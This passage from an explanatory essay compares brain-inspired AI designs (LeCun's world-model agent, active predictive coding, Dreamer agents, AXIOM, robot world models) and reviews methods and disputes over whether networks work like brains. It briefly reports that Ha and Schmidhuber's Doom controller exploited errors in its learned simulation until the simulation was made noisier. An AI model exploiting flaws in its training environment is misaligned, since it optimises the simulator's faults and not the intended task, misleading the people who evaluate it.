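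Planning like this is slow, and the agent has only one world model, so it can plan for only one task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a fast mode, in which a policy picks an action directly from the current state. The policy learns by copying the slow mode's plans, much as a new driver thinks through every gear change at first and later changes gear without thinking.

In the world model, one network, the encoder, summarizes the present input, and a second network predicts the summary of what comes next rather than the raw images or sounds. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun compares this to the gas laws, which predict the pressure of a gas while ignoring where each molecule is. If the encoder gave every input the same summary, the prediction would always be perfect but useless, so training also pushes the summaries to keep as much information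 about the input as possible.

LeCun gives reinforcement learning a small role. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, explain that an ordinary reinforcement learner has to act to find out what reward it will get. LeCun's agent contains its own cost function, so it can work out the cost of a state it has only imagined. LeCun's slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) recommend abandoning generative models in favor of predicting summaries, and reinforcement learning in favor of planning. They keep reinforcement learning only for correcting the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't work out as predicted.

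LeCun therefore agrees that an intelligent machine needs a world model, a critic and an actor, but rejects both generative models and reinforcement learning. His rejection is less complete than it appears in the slides, because he says the critic learns much as it does in existing actor-critic methods. He also objects to the term AGI because he considers human intelligence specialized.

The design also has a large gap in the configurator, a module that is supposed to break a task into subgoals and adjust all the other modules to suit each one. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and doesn't specify how it would find the subgoals.

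### How active predictive coding runs

LeCun suggests that the brain has a single world model, somewhere in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Rao and colleagues favor active predictive coding, the theory that every area of the cortex has its own. They argue from anatomy that the cortex has a similar structure throughout, and that even the primary visual cortex sends output to older parts of the brain that control movement.

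In this theory, each area computes a policy, which picks an action from the present state (aₜ = π(sₜ)), and a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state and that action (sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)). The world model takes the policy's action as input, and the policy takes the predicted state, so an area can run forward through a series of imagined states and actions. When the animal actually moves, signals from the senses and the movement centers correct the predictions.

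The areas form a hierarchy. An action at a higher level, such as "drive to the store", sets up a policy for the level below, which might walk to the garage, start the car and so on, rather than moving any muscles itself. A state at the higher level also sets up the world model below, because different things happen in a garage and on a road. The lower level runs until it reaches its subgoal, runs out of time or meets an error it can't correct, and then control returns to the level above. The system can reuse the same step in many plans. Walking to the garage, for example, is also the first step in driving to work.

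Rao and colleagues want to rebuild large AI models along these lines. World models at several levels would predict what happens next, and each could be a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Separate policy networks would choose outward actions, such as using a tool, and inward ones, such as searching memory or simulating another step. A language model could be one of the predictors, or it could stay outside the system and put the system's conclusions into words.

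They object to current training mainly because a language model produces predictions and actions in the same stream of text, so rewarding it for good actions also changes its predictions. If the world model is separate, an agent can keep it when the task changes and learn only a new policy. They report that this separation helped earlier, smaller versions of the design transfer between tasks. They also cite language models' failures at planning and at puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, but those failures date from 2025 or earlier and are weak evidence of what the best current models lack.

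### Five proposals compared

Dargazany describes Doya's 1999 scheme as combining forward models in the cerebellum, which predict the results of actions, with reward predictors in the basal ganglia. He presents this as similar to his own scheme, although his makes the cortex the generator and the cerebellum the actor. Of the two main routes through the basal ganglia, he makes the direct pathway the critic and the indirect pathway the discriminator.

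In *A new version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is out!*, Steven Byrnes proposes that the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented. In his account, the cortex learns a world model from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply a reward function that evolution built in. He argues that prediction alone can't produce goals. For example, MuZero, a game-playing program with a learned model, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. In his scheme, a "thought generator" produces plans, and learned "thought assessors" estimate how well those plans will turn out.

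| Proposal | World model | Critic | Actor | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doya (1999) | Cerebellum | Basal ganglia | Basal ganglia | Signal carried by dopamine neurons |
| Dargazany (2020) | Cortex | Basal ganglia, direct pathway | Cerebellum | Discriminator, in the indirect pathway |
| LeCun (2022) | Prefrontal cortex | Prefrontal cortex | Premotor cortex | Fixed costs, in the amygdala and parts of the basal ganglia |
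| Byrnes | Cortex | Thought assessors, partly in the striatum | Thought generator, in the cortex | Hypothalamus and brainstem |
| Rao and colleagues (2025) | Every cortical area | No area named | Every cortical area | No area named |

Doya's matching fits the evidence for a critic and an actor in the striatum, but Dargazany's is especially hard to reconcile with the evidence on the basal ganglia. According to Fujiyama and colleagues, the usual view is that the direct pathway releases wanted movements and the indirect pathway holds back unwanted ones. On that view, both pathways look more like parts of an actor. In mice, stimulating the direct pathway also acts as a reward, and stimulating the indirect pathway acts as a punishment. None of this suggests that the indirect pathway compares real experience with imagined experience, as a discriminator would.

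LeCun calls his matching somewhat speculative and says he didn't design the system as a model of the brain. The matching therefore adds little support to the claim that the design is brain-like, though it would also be unfair to judge it as a finished theory of neuroscience.

### How much "brain-like" rules out

The five proposals disagree about what to build as well as about anatomy. An engineer following LeCun would build one world model and share it among all tasks. One following Rao would build many, each with its own policy, and one following Dargazany would train a generator against a discriminator. If all these machines count as brain-like, the label does little to help an engineer choose between them. The argument from the brain also becomes hard to refute, because if one design fails, supporters of the argument can say that a different design was the brain-like one.

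A defender could reply that the location of the parts doesn't matter, since a computer has no brain areas. In most of the proposals, an intelligent system needs a learned model of the world, a way to judge situations and a way to choose actions. LeCun and Byrnes place the source of reward in different brain areas, but both think it is built in rather than learned. If having these parts is what makes the brain intelligent, rough agreement on them may be enough.

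This is a reasonable defense of the list, but it weakens the appeal to the brain. LeCun points out that engineers have used predictive models to choose actions since the 1950s, under the name model-predictive control. A controller in a chemical plant can have a model, a cost to minimize and a method for choosing actions, and nobody expects it to become generally intelligent. Learning is a large addition in the newer designs, but an engineer could have added it without looking at a brain. Engineers can learn something new from the brain only if the details matter, and the proposals disagree about the details.

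Experiments could settle some of these disagreements, such as the one between Doya and Dargazany about the cerebellum. Researchers could train rats to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar water, then let them eat pellets until they wanted no more. They could then briefly switch off the cerebellum's output while both levers were available and neither gave any food. If the cerebellum holds the world model, the rats should keep pressing but no longer avoid the pellet lever, because they can't predict what each lever leads to. If the cerebellum is the actor, the trained pressing should break down.

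Problems with the cerebellum also make movements clumsy, so the researchers would need to check that the rats could still make similar untrained movements, such as reaching for food. If the rats pressed normally and still avoided the pellet lever, the result would count against both schemes.

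## What agents built from world models and actor-critic learning have achieved

Since 2018, engineers have built agents that learn a world model from images and practice inside it, although neuroscientists have not settled which parts of the brain act as actor and critic. Much of the evidence that combining generative models with reinforcement learning performs well comes from these agents.

### How imagination training works

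Imagination training is Sutton's Dyna with neural networks in place of tables. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the best-known version, DreamerV3, which repeats this cycle:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it received.
2. An encoder compresses each stored image into a short code.
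3. The world model learns to predict the next code from earlier codes and actions. It also learns to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, while a decoder learns to reconstruct the image from the code.
4. Starting from a stored moment, the actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next code and reward, and the actor picks again. DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps in this way, working only with codes and drawing no images.
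5. The critic learns to estimate future reward from the imagined sequences.
6. The actor becomes more likely to choose actions that turned out better than the critic expected.

During real play, DreamerV3's actor picks each action directly, without looking ahead. Zidan and colleagues call this background planning, because the agent does its planning during training and can then act quickly. In LeCun's slow mode, by contrast, the agent predicts the results of possible actions before each decision.

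The critic needs a target to learn from. An ordinary TD target depends heavily on the critic's own guess about the next state, which may be badly wrong early in training. Adding up all the imagined rewards instead depends heavily on the world model, whose errors tend to build up the further ahead it predicts. The λ-return (lambda-return) is a compromise:

R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)v_t+1 + λR_t+1]

Here r_t is the imagined reward for the current step, v_t+1 is the critic's value for the next state, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At the end of the imagined sequence, R is simply the critic's value for the last state. If the world model predicts that the episode is over, everything after r_t drops out. (The DreamerV3 paper prints v_t where the standard formula has v_t+1.)

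Suppose a novice baker imagines three steps: letting shaped dough rise, putting it in the oven, and taking out the loaf. The tasting comes later, so all three rewards are 0. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the calculation runs backward from the loaf:

| State | Critic's value | λ-return |
|---|---|---|
| Baked loaf | 10 | 10 |
| Dough in the oven | 6 | 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10) = 9 |
| Risen dough | 4 | 0.9 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 9) = 6.75 |
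| Shaped dough | 3 | 0.9 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6.75) ≈ 4.84 |

The critic raises its value for shaped dough from 3 toward 4.84, and the actor becomes more likely to let the dough rise. With λ = 0, the target would have been only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the critic would have needed more rounds of training to connect shaped dough with a finished loaf. With λ = 1, the target would have been 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, which is a good target only if the world model predicted all three steps correctly.

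DreamerV3 sets the discount factor γ at 0.997, so a reward keeps about 95% of its value at 16 steps away and about 5% at 1,000 steps. In a long game, most of the rewards that matter lie beyond the imagined sequence, and the agent depends on the critic to estimate them.

### From a controller without a critic to DreamerV3

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built agents for a car-racing game and a simple version of the shooting game Doom. One network compressed each image, a recurrent network predicted the next compressed image, and a very small controller chose the actions. For Doom, the controller learned entirely inside a simulation generated by the recurrent network and then played the real game. The researchers had to make the simulation more random to stop the controller from exploiting the simulation's errors.

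Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an actor could learn from imagined images, but their controller had no critic. They trained it with an evolutionary method, which tries many variations and favors the ones that score best. The first Dreamer agent, published in 2019, trained both an actor and a critic in imagination.

DreamerV3 used one set of settings for more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including 57 Atari games, 3D mazes and simulated robots. This is difficult because one game may give rewards a thousand times larger than another, and researchers usually have to retune an algorithm for each new kind of task. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a function called symlog:

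symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

This turns 1 into about 0.7 and 1,000 into about 6.9. DreamerV3 also scales down large returns before using them to train the actor.

With these settings, DreamerV3 matched or beat most of the algorithms that specialists had tuned for each group of tasks. One exception was a test that allows only two hours of play on each Atari game, where EfficientZero still held the record, though under somewhat different conditions. DreamerV3 also beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that has no world model, in every group. These results support the claim that the combination performs well, but they don't isolate the effect of the world model, because DreamerV3 and PPO differ in many other ways.

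DreamerV3 is a single algorithm that trains a new network for each task, and the network that learned an Atari game can't control a simulated robot. Zhu defines the goal for a generalist agent as a single policy that earns high reward across many environments and tasks. DreamerV3 doesn't attempt this, and Hafner and colleagues leave learning one world model across domains to future work.

### Diamonds from scratch

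DreamerV3 is best known for learning to find diamonds in the game Minecraft, where every episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to collect or make a series of items in order, such as wood, a stone pickaxe and an iron pickaxe. The agent received rewards for obtaining these items but had no human recordings to copy. Every agent the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Each used one graphics processor for nine days. An earlier agent, OpenAI's VPT, had also found diamonds, but it learned partly from human play and used 720 processors, also for nine days.

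The task was somewhat easier than the game people play. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single command and break a block without holding a key down. Finding at least one diamond during training also doesn't show how often an agent can find one.

Two training signals shape the world model's codes, one from reconstructing the image and the other from predicting reward and value. Hafner and colleagues blocked each signal in turn on 14 tasks and found that performance depended mainly on the reconstruction signal.

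This result counts against LeCun's view that reconstruction is never the right objective. It doesn't refute that view, because the experiment did not include his alternative, a world model that predicts only summaries. Both versions of DreamerV3 also trained on imagined experience, so the experiment did not measure how much that training helped.

### Dreamer 4: learning only from recordings

Dreamer 4 is a better test of imagination. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never let it practice in the real game. They chose this restriction because running a half-trained robot can be slow, expensive or dangerous.

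Training had three phases. First, a world model with 2 billion parameters learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Next, the agent learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards on 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. In the last phase, the actor and critic practiced inside the world model, which no longer changed. The actor learned from whether an action did better or worse than the critic expected, but not by how much. A penalty for straying too far from the imitation policy kept its behavior close to human play.

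The researchers then tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes of the real game:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, trained only on recordings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from the language and image model Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
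| The same agent after imagination training (Dreamer 4) | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings, and it did so in 7 of 1,000 episodes. The results for the iron pickaxe are better evidence that practice in the world model helps, because the agent succeeded at that task more often. Practice raised the success rate from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time in successful episodes from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Practice made almost no difference for the stone pickaxe, which the agent could already make in about nine out of ten episodes.

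The world model helped more as a starting point than as a simulated environment to practice in. Before any imagination training, an imitation agent that started with what the world model had learned scored 16.9%, against 0.6% for one that started from scratch. This comparison is less controlled, though, because the world model had also seen parts of the recordings that the other agent had not.

A third contribution came from people, who gave the agent a fixed list of 25 instructions to follow during the test, from mining ten logs to mining a diamond. When the researchers removed the task inputs from the imitation agent that started from the world model, its success rate for the iron pickaxe fell from 16.9% to 0.1%. Dreamer 4 therefore did not work out for itself how to divide the search for a diamond into steps. LeCun gives this job to his unspecified configurator, and Hafner and colleagues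 name it as a problem for future work.

Dreamer 4 reportedly used 100 times less data than VPT, which learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video. An imitation agent with no world model and no task inputs, trained only on Dreamer 4's smaller set of recordings, made a stone pickaxe in 8.8% of episodes, while VPT never made one. Imagination was therefore not the main reason for the improvement over VPT.

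Unlike DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 can do several tasks with one network, such as mining coal or crafting a stick, depending on the task it receives. But all 20 tasks belong to one game, and many are steps toward getting a diamond.

### Playing inside the model

A person also played inside Dreamer 4's world model, as if it were the game, and completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat. In the best earlier Minecraft model tested, the player completed 5, and large structures would appear after the player had placed only a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

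Most of the model's knowledge came from video with no record of the players' actions. With all the video but only 100 hours of recorded actions, it reached 85% of the full model's accuracy on one measure and 100% on another, where 0% is the accuracy of a model trained without recorded actions. A model trained with recorded actions only from Minecraft's ordinary world could also predict much of what actions would do in the game's two other dimensions, one full of lava and the other of black towers. Its training data included video of these dimensions, but not the accompanying actions. This suggests that a world model could learn a great deal from ordinary videos, although this is much easier to show in a game with fixed rules than in the real world.

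### A stronger agent that is less like the brain

DreamerV3's world model is a recurrent network. At each step, it updates a running summary of what has happened and discards the image. Dreamer 4 replaces this network with a transformer, which keeps the last 192 frames and can look back at any of them. Hafner and colleagues made the change because the recurrent design, though efficient, was hard to scale up to varied data. The transformer produces each new frame by starting with random noise and cleaning it up in four passes.

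Dreamer 4's transformer draws on a stored record of the last ten seconds. The brain has many recurrent connections, and it seems more natural to describe it as keeping a running summary. James Whittington and colleagues have found mathematical links between transformers and models of the hippocampus, so one could still argue that the two are alike, but that was not why the engineers chose a transformer. Unlike any animal, Dreamer 4 also learned without ever acting in the world.

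Dreamer 4 has a world model, an actor and a critic, so it fits the broad description of a brain-like agent as well as DreamerV3 does. Its details are less brain-like than DreamerV3's, but it can handle more realistic images and controls. An agent's capability can therefore increase while its resemblance to the brain decreases, so neither is evidence of the other.

Dreamer 4 moved closer to Rao and colleagues' brain-inspired proposal in one respect. They object that training a language model to act well also changes its predictions. In Dreamer 4, the parts of the transformer that choose actions can use the world model's predictions, but those predictions can't depend directly on the task. Hafner and colleagues designed it this way to prevent the predictions from reflecting the agent's goal instead of the effects of its actions.

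### AXIOM, a rival from brain theory

The agent in *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) is based on active inference, the theory that animals act to make their expectations come true. It does not use neural networks or the gradient-based training they need. It uses reward, which it learns to predict, but has no learned critic or actor.

AXIOM assumes that the world consists of objects that move in simple ways and sometimes affect each other. It divides each image into colored objects, sorts them into types, and describes their movement with a small set of patterns, such as falling or moving left. If no existing pattern fits its observations, it adds a new one. Every 500 frames it tries merging similar patterns, so that after losing points when a ball hits the bottom of the screen in a few places, it can learn that a hit anywhere along the bottom loses points. To choose an action,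 it simulates several sequences of actions and picks the one with the best combination of expected reward and new information.

AXIOM had a higher average score than DreamerV3 in seven of ten simple games, tied in one and did worse in two, with both limited to 10,000 steps per game. In Hunt, AXIOM scored 206 and DreamerV3 scored 6, but in Cross, AXIOM scored −68 and DreamerV3 scored −27. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters, while DreamerV3 had 420 million.

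The comparison favors AXIOM because its developers designed the games with plain, single-colored objects that suit its built-in assumptions, while DreamerV3 has to learn from scratch that objects exist. Heins and colleagues also found that DreamerV3 improved with more time in games where it had seemed to play at random. They acknowledge that they engineered AXIOM's assumptions by hand and leave more complex games such as Minecraft to future work.

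AXIOM's ablations are also a reason for caution in crediting its success to the brain theory behind it. Seeking new information is one of the most distinctive parts of active inference, but AXIOM's average score was higher without it in eight of the ten games, though many of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Merging patterns mattered much more in some games. Without it, the score in Hunt fell from 206 to 48. AXIOM also learned each game separately, so the results show that one algorithm can learn ten games quickly, but not that a single agent can play them all.

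### Robots in 2026

Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on robot recordings, and people could steer the robot in the predicted video to pick up objects or turn over a bowl. This tested only the video predictions, and Dreamer 4 did not control a real robot. In 2026, other researchers used world models to train real robots.

Most of these systems start with a robot policy already trained on human demonstrations and then improve it. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised a robot's average success rate on four tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The best competing policy, π0.5, averaged 61.4%. These figures don't show whether reinforcement learning without a world model would have helped as much.

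*Imagine-RL* (2026) describes an actor-critic system whose critic can use a world model's predictions about each action the robot might take. On four tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, its success rate was about 24% higher than that of a reinforcement learning method whose critic had no world model. But Imagine-RL also added a way to use past images and force measurements, so the world model may not account for all of the improvement.

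*WorldSample* (2026) reports an average success rate of 82% on five tasks, compared with 56% to 69% for three other methods that had the same number of demonstrations and the same rules for human help. On two of the tasks, it reached 95% with a third to a half fewer steps on the real robot. Its success rate on the hardest task was 42%.

World models help only if they are accurate enough. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), researchers improved the same starting policies with two world models, one of which followed the robot's actions more closely. That model led to success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher on four real tasks. With the weaker model, the policies for packing a box and collecting pens did not improve, or got worse. Each rate came from only 25 trials, so 12 points is a difference of three trials, but the more accurate model did better on all four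 tasks. *Dream to Remember* (2026) reports that one of its world models was not accurate enough for optimizing a policy inside it.

These robots show more than the early game-playing agents did, because real objects slip and jam in ways that no programmer specified. But they don't yet show that one agent can learn many kinds of task. Imagine-RL trains separately for each task, and the comparison between the two world models also took the tasks one at a time. The general part of such a system is usually its initial policy, which learned mostly by imitation.

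### Reading the rules instead of learning them

Language models that write code are the newest challenge to imagination training on simulated tasks. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex the source code of simulated environments, including battles from the game StarCraft, grid mazes and physical control tasks. Codex read the source code and wrote a program to control the player, which it could then test and revise. The finished program chose its actions without further help from the language model.

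These programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning while using much less experience. For some tasks, Codex wrote an effective program without any trial and error. This shows that an agent doesn't have to learn its world model from experience, or train an actor and a critic for each task. It doesn't show that an agent can do without a world model, because the source code serves as one. Codex is also more general than DreamerV3 in that the same agent wrote the programs for all the tasks, although each program was still specialized.

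This method requires the environment's source code, which physical settings such as kitchens don't have. It therefore weakens the case for imagination training most in games and simulations, where that training has its longest record of success, and least in robotics.

### What the companies have shown

Fortune (2026) reported in May that Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li had each raised roughly $1 billion for their world-model companies. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has said much more about its aims than about its results. At a conference in July, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI has also partnered with the healthcare company Nabla. According to VentureBeat, they plan to simulate the complexity of busy medical settings and reduce the mental load on staff.

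In September, Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and did not discuss its product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. LeCun continues his research at New York University separately from AMI, so results from it aren't evidence of what AMI has built. In November, NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) described a world model, developed with LeCun, that adjusts during planning when the world doesn't behave as it predicted.

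AMI's success would support only part of the argument for combining generative models with reinforcement learning, because LeCun rejects generative models and gives reinforcement learning a minor role.

Danijar Hafner, who invented Dreamer, now runs a company called Embo, which he describes on his website as "building the brain for general robots to help people around the world". That is Embo's goal, and "brain" here means a robot's control system, not a claim about neuroscience. Hafner did the work on DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 at Google DeepMind, so those results show what the method can do but aren't Embo's achievements.

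## How to test whether a network works like a brain

An agent such as Dreamer 4 can have a world model, an actor and a critic without using them the way a brain does. To support the claim that an agent works like a brain, researchers have to show that the two do the same job in a similar way, and most of the usual comparisons don't show this.

### Three levels of comparison

David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels at which people can understand a system that processes information. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, describe them roughly as follows:

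- Problem: what the system has to work out.
- Algorithm: the steps it takes and the internal representations it uses.
- Implementation: the physical parts that carry out the steps.

Two children can solve the same problem, 27 + 15, with different algorithms. One adds the columns and carries the 1, and the other counts up from 27 on their fingers. A calculator that adds column by column uses the first child's algorithm but implements it differently.

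If both children answer 42, we learn only that they can solve the same problem. Their mistakes are more informative. A child who forgets to carry gets 32, while a child who miscounts is more likely to get 41 or 43. Researchers also compare internal activity to try to identify the algorithm, and compare wiring and cell types to study the implementation.

The argument from the brain depends on the network and the brain using matching algorithms. Solving the same problem is not enough, since many designs can do that, and most proponents don't claim that the implementation matches too. However, the three levels of problem, algorithm and implementation may not be fully separate. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* reports that Poggio himself questioned their separation decades later.

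### How researchers score similarity

The most common measure uses regression to predict neurons from the units of a network. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) follows a typical recipe:

1. Show the same images to the network and to people or monkeys, and record the activity in both.
2. Using nine tenths of the images, find the weighted sum of network units that best predicts each neuron.
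3. Predict the neuron's responses to the other tenth, and repeat until every image has had a turn.
4. Calculate the correlation between predicted and actual responses, and correct it for noise.

The prediction for one neuron is

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where the x's are the activities of the network's units, and the regression chooses the weights w and the constant b. The noise correction is necessary because a neuron never responds in exactly the same way twice, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. If the best possible correlation is 0.8 and the model reaches 0.6, a simple correction gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

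Representational similarity analysis needs no fitted weights. Researchers measure how differently the network responds to the two images in each pair, do the same for the brain, and check whether the two sets of differences match.

Both measures can give the same score to different mechanisms. Suppose the test images are two bananas and two strawberries, and a neuron that responds to long shapes fires 10 times a second for each banana and twice a second for each strawberry. Network A has a unit that outputs 1 for long objects and 0 for others, and network B has one that does the same for yellow objects. Both units output 1 for the bananas and 0 for the strawberries, so the formula ŷ = 8x + 2, where x is the unit's output, predicts the neuron's firing rate perfectly from either one. Representational similarity can't separate the networks either, for the same reason. A banana painted red would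 separate them, because the neuron would still fire 10 times a second, as network A predicts, but network B would predict 2.

### The dispute over benchmarks for vision

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) argues that real benchmarks have the same weakness. Its main example is Brain-Score, which rates networks on how well they predict brain activity and behavior. One Brain-Score dataset comes from two macaques that saw thousands of images of objects in different sizes, positions and orientations. Brain-Score averages over all of these, so the result doesn't show how the monkeys or the network handle size or position. Another dataset comes from an experiment that compared photographs with line drawings to find out how much networks rely on shape, but Brain-Score averages over that comparison too.

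Bowers and colleagues want researchers to run controlled experiments, changing one feature at a time, as with the red banana. They say that networks explain almost no findings from the psychology of vision.

Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, agree that current networks miss many of these findings. But they argue that researchers don't have to choose between benchmarks and controlled experiments, because natural images test things that a simplified experiment might leave out. They also argue that failures lead to better models. For instance, after researchers found that networks relied too much on texture, others developed training methods that made networks rely more on larger-scale structure. A network can also make a prediction about any image, unlike a theory stated only in words.

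Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accepted that some claims for networks are exaggerated, but said that networks often later succeed where they now fail. Other commentators, including Martin Schrimpf, who led the work on Brain-Score, objected that the critics had produced no alternative model. Bowers and colleagues replied that they had never proposed abandoning networks, and that models should put explanation before prediction.

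Golan and colleagues also say that nobody can refute neural networks in general, because a network can implement any mechanism. This is a good defense of using networks in neuroscience, but it makes the resemblance claim harder to support. Finding some network that predicts brain activity is little evidence for any particular design, such as an actor joined to a critic.

Matching errors is a stricter test than matching average scores, but the result depends on the choice of images. *Distinguishing mirror from glass* used images that people systematically misjudge. The model that best matched human judgments was a network, but it still agreed with the average person less well than individual people did. Even a good match need not mean that a network works like a brain. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* found that people and networks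 responded similarly to changes in the stimulus, and suggests that the stimulus itself, rather than a shared mechanism, may explain the similarity.

### Do better AI models predict the brain better?

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that recognized objects better also tended to better predict the responses of neurons in a monkey's higher visual cortex. If that pattern continued, progress in AI would automatically produce better models of the brain.

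More recent work gives reasons to doubt it. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) reports that networks' strategies for recognizing objects differ more from people's as the networks become larger and more accurate. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) states a similar conclusion in its title.

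Similarity to the brain can also improve when performance does not. *Improving Unsupervised Task-driven Models of Ventral Visual Stream via Relative Position Predictivity* (2025) describes a network trained to learn where parts of an image are relative to one another. The network's similarity score for V1 rose from about 0.22 to 0.25, but it also got better at recognizing objects, which might have explained the rise. The researchers therefore made another comparison in which recognition did not improve, and the similarity scores were still higher.

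The regression may hide differences between networks. According to *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026), networks with the same architecture and training images tend to predict cortical activity about equally well. When the researchers let the regression use only a few network units to predict each neuron, trained networks differed more clearly from networks with random weights. A regression that combines many units can apparently make fairly good predictions even from an untrained network.

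*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) proposes using other people's brains as the standard. Eight people had viewed the same natural images during fMRI. The researchers identified the response patterns in one person's brain that they could predict from another's, then checked which of these they could also predict from a vision model. They found that a model's overall accuracy can hide mismatches with the brain.

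### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Another way to check a method is to use it on a machine that people already understand. Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in an early Atari games console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

First they removed the transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists damage parts of a brain to see what an animal can no longer do. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. A researcher who didn't know how processors work might conclude that some of these were "Donkey Kong transistors", but they perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that the game happened to need.

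Next they measured how each transistor's activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, much like neurons in V1, but had no direct role in setting it. Other methods detected some real features of the processor, such as its clock signal, but none revealed how it reads and carries out an instruction.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, but argue that the processor should be easier to analyze because it has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts. They also concede that they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. So their study shows that a part can be necessary for a task without being specialized for it, but not that experiments that damage or silence brain areas are useless.

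Jonas and Kording also say that a hypothesis about the right structure would be fairly easy to test. For example, someone who already understood binary addition could look for a circuit that adds. Dopamine researchers have this advantage because they know from the TD formula what to look for.

### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons near the hippocampus. Each one fires when an animal is at any of many places that form a triangular grid. They help with path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements, as people do when crossing a dark room. In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues, including Hassabis, reported that units resembling grid cells emerged in a network trained on path integration. This looked like strong evidence that a network can develop the brain's solution to a task just by learning to do that task.

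Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to find out how often networks that learn to track position develop units resembling grid cells. Each network received an animal's simulated velocity in a square arena 2.2 meters wide and had to estimate the animal's position. The researchers varied the type of network, the training method and the form of the answer, staying close to settings that had already produced grids. If even one unit looked enough like a grid cell, they counted the network as possibly having grid cells. Most networks learned to locate the animal to within 10 centimeters, but few developed grid-like units.

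Whether grids appeared depended on what the network was trained to output. Networks that output coordinates did not develop grids, and neither did networks that output the activity of artificial place cells with one simple peak each. Grids appeared when each artificial place cell had a peak surrounded by a ring of inhibition, which real place cells lack. The width of the peak also determined the spacing of the grid, so the spacing was not a prediction about the brain. When the researchers made the artificial place cells vary as real ones do, the grids disappeared.

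In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) defend the connection between path integration and grids. They trained three kinds of network, and all three learned hexagonal grids when the place cells had the inhibitory ring and the units' activity (or, in one network, the connections) could not be negative. Their theory explains that the ring favors patterns that repeat at a particular spacing, while the constraint against negative values favors hexagons over squares. But one of the three networks did no path integration, which suggests that the task did not produce the grids.

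*Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) describes a separate reply from Sorscher's group. The group took the criticism as an accusation of hidden fine-tuning and said the theory already covered the new results. They also presented evidence that grids survive changes in the width of the place cells, and new code that produced grids from simple peaks. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the group had tested only widths of 11 to 13 centimeters, and that grids were very sensitive to width between 8 and 20 centimeters. They also found that the new code produced square grids, which disappeared when they changed training details that path integration did not need.

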